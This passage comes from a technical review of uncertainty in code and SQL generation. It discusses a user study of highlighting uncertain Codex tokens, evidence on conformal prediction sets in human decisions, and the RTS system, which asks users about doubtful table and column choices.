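Removal then matters only for harder tasks or stricter error levels. Suppose a model is wrong 5 per cent of the time and a bank wants ε = 1 per cent. The ideal selector blanks 4 per cent of the outputs, while random blanking has to remove 80 per cent. Better models therefore make the quality of the confidence score more important at strict error levels. The remaining errors could also become harder to find, if they are the ones the model is most confident about.

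The models Kotte tested are still far from this point on some tasks. Even the model with 72 billion parameters was wrong about 70 per cent of the time on Natural Questions when it answered without reference material. Newer models should do better, but developers also tend to give better models harder tasks.

### How programmers use marked code

Measuring how many nodes are removed doesn't show whether the resulting holes help users. Khakhar and colleagues did not test their partial programs on programmers, and they write that user studies would be needed to compare ways of presenting a set. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) provide the closest evidence in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, but they highlighted uncertain code instead of removing it.

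Thirty programmers at a technology company each worked on three short Python tasks, with a limit of ten minutes per task. Each task came with a faulty solution from Codex. Each programmer saw one solution without highlights, one with highlights on the tokens to which Codex had given a low probability, and one with highlights from an "edit model", which marked the tokens that at least four of six earlier programmers had changed when correcting the same solution. Both kinds of highlighting marked about the same amount of text.

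| | No highlights | Low token probability | Edit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Unit tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Highlights based on token probabilities gave no measurable benefit. They often fell on correct code, such as the start of a function or the name of a new variable, where the model had many good options. With highlights from the edit model, programmers were significantly faster than with those based on token probabilities, and they added significantly less code than without highlights. They also passed more tests, but that difference could be due to chance.

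Highlighting changed what programmers did only when the highlights were plausible. Programmers kept 35 per cent of the tokens that the edit model highlighted, compared with 54 per cent of the same tokens when they were not highlighted. For low-probability tokens, they kept 74 per cent with highlighting and 77 per cent without it.

The edit model is close to a best case, because the researchers built it from corrections to the same solutions they used in the study. The time limit also makes the results harder to interpret, since 70 per cent of the attempts without highlights ran into it. Still, the result counts against placing holes by token probability, because those holes would probably often land on the same harmless code. A misplaced hole is also worse than a misplaced highlight, because it makes the programmer rewrite correct code as well as distracting them.

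Highlights, like holes, can't mark missing code, and one task showed the danger of this. The solution converted numbers to base 7 but added an extra zero to every result, and the edit model marked that zero. Deleting it was enough to pass the tests, but the program still didn't handle one special case. Three of the nine programmers who saw this mark submitted the incomplete program, about the same share as in the other two groups, but they submitted it sooner. Several programmers also said they assumed unmarked code was correct.

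In interviews, participants generally preferred marks on single tokens to one score for the whole program, and some suggested marking lines or blocks as a compromise. When the model was very uncertain, they preferred no suggestion to one full of highlights. This preference supports a low limit on the number of holes and suggests that returning a nearly empty partial program is no better than returning nothing.

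### Decisions with prediction sets

There is more direct evidence that sets can help in simple classification. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) describes a preregistered experiment that measured accuracy and speed. The paper compares conformal sets with another kind of set that had the same measured coverage, so a difference in coverage could not explain the improvement named in the title. In such tasks, people can read the whole set and pick from it, whereas with a partial program they have to supply the answer themselves.

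Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, arguing that the value of prediction sets for decisions is still unclear because coverage has no clear connection with people's goals or how they use a set. If a set with 90 per cent coverage contains two queries, a user who has to run one of them would want to know how probable each is, which coverage does not provide. Knowing that the right query is probably in the set is more useful to someone who will check every candidate anyway.

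### Asking at the uncertain point

A system can ask the user about a doubtful part instead of removing it, and then continue. RTS, which Chen and colleagues built for SQL, does this during schema linking, the step in which a model lists the tables and columns that a query needs.

It looks for branching points, the tokens at which the model's list first departs from the correct one. Since token probabilities were no help, the researchers trained small classifiers on the model's internal states. On BIRD, a benchmark of questions about large and untidy databases, these classifiers ranked a branching point above an ordinary token about 97 per cent of the time. When RTS detects a branching point, it stops and works out which table or column the model is about to name. It can then do one of three things:

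- abstain;
- let a second model judge whether the table or column is relevant;
- put this question to the user, who names the right one if the answer is no.

The model then continues from the corrected text. More than 90 per cent of the faulty lists had only one or two branching points, so a few answers are usually enough.

The table shows the results on BIRD. Accuracy is the share of lists that are exactly right, and in the middle two rows it covers only the lists that RTS completed.

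| | Tables right | Columns right | Abstentions or questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 80% | 75% | – |
| RTS abstains | 99% | 97% | 32% (tables), 36% (columns) |
| A second model decides | 91% | 90% | 13% (tables), 20% (columns) |
| RTS asks the user | 97% | 96% | 33% |

For tables, RTS reduced the error from the model's base rate of 20 per cent to about 1 per cent among completed lists. Kotte's bound implies that an ideal selector would have had to abstain on about 19 per cent of the inputs to reach that rate. RTS abstained on 32 per cent, so its score is imperfect but far more informative than chance. When RTS consulted the user instead of abstaining, it completed every list, but about two in five of its interruptions were unnecessary.

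The formal guarantee is weaker than these results. Each classifier's prediction set contains the right label, "branching point" or "ordinary token", with probability at least 90 per cent, and combining several classifiers lowers the guaranteed level to 80 per cent. These probabilities are averages over all tokens, very few of which are branching points, so a classifier that labelled every token as ordinary could satisfy the guarantee without detecting any errors. Calibrating on branching points alone would fix this. In the experiments, however, the share of branching points that RTS detected was above the nominal level.

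The approach also depends on how accurately the user answers. Chen and colleagues tested this on 100 questions with ten undergraduates who had never used SQL and ten students who knew it well. With the beginners' answers, 96 per cent of the table lists and 93 per cent of the column lists were right, compared with 98 and 96 per cent with the experts' answers. Beginners had most trouble with columns in the hardest questions, where they did not understand names such as "T-BIL", for total bilirubin.

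Better lists led to better queries. With the lists from RTS, a model with 7 billion parameters answered 64.7 per cent of the BIRD questions correctly, compared with 55.8 per cent with the best earlier method. With perfect lists it reached 66.2 per cent, so about a third of the queries were wrong even when the tables and columns were right. The concert query would be one of these, because a wrong year is not a schema error and RTS would never prompt the user about it.

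A partial program could fill this gap, since its holes can be anywhere in the query. For `t2.year > ??`, the system could keep 2013 as a suggestion and prompt the user for the intended year. If the model's year was right, the user would spend a few seconds confirming it, and the query would stay complete.
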